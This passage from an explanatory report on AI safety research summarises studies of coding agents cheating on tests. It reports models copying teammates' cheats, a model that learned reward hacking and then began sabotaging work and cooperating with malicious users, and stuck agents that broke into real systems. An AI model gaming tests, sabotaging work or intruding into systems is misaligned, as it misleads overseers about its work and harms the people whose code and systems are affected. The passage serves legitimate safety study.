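Claude Opus 5.5 was a clear exception in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, training can work where a label or a reported penalty did not. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The good result in Vaid's test is therefore weak evidence about other models or other kinds of task.

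*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper example. Researchers at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had trained it to do. After ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did stopping the model from cheating in the first place.

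Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often don't carry over from individual agents to groups. Vaid therefore recommends that developers test their models while the models can see other agents' graded work. A test of whether an agent obeys the law should probably also include tasks it can't complete, since many of the agents that broke into real systems had been stuck.
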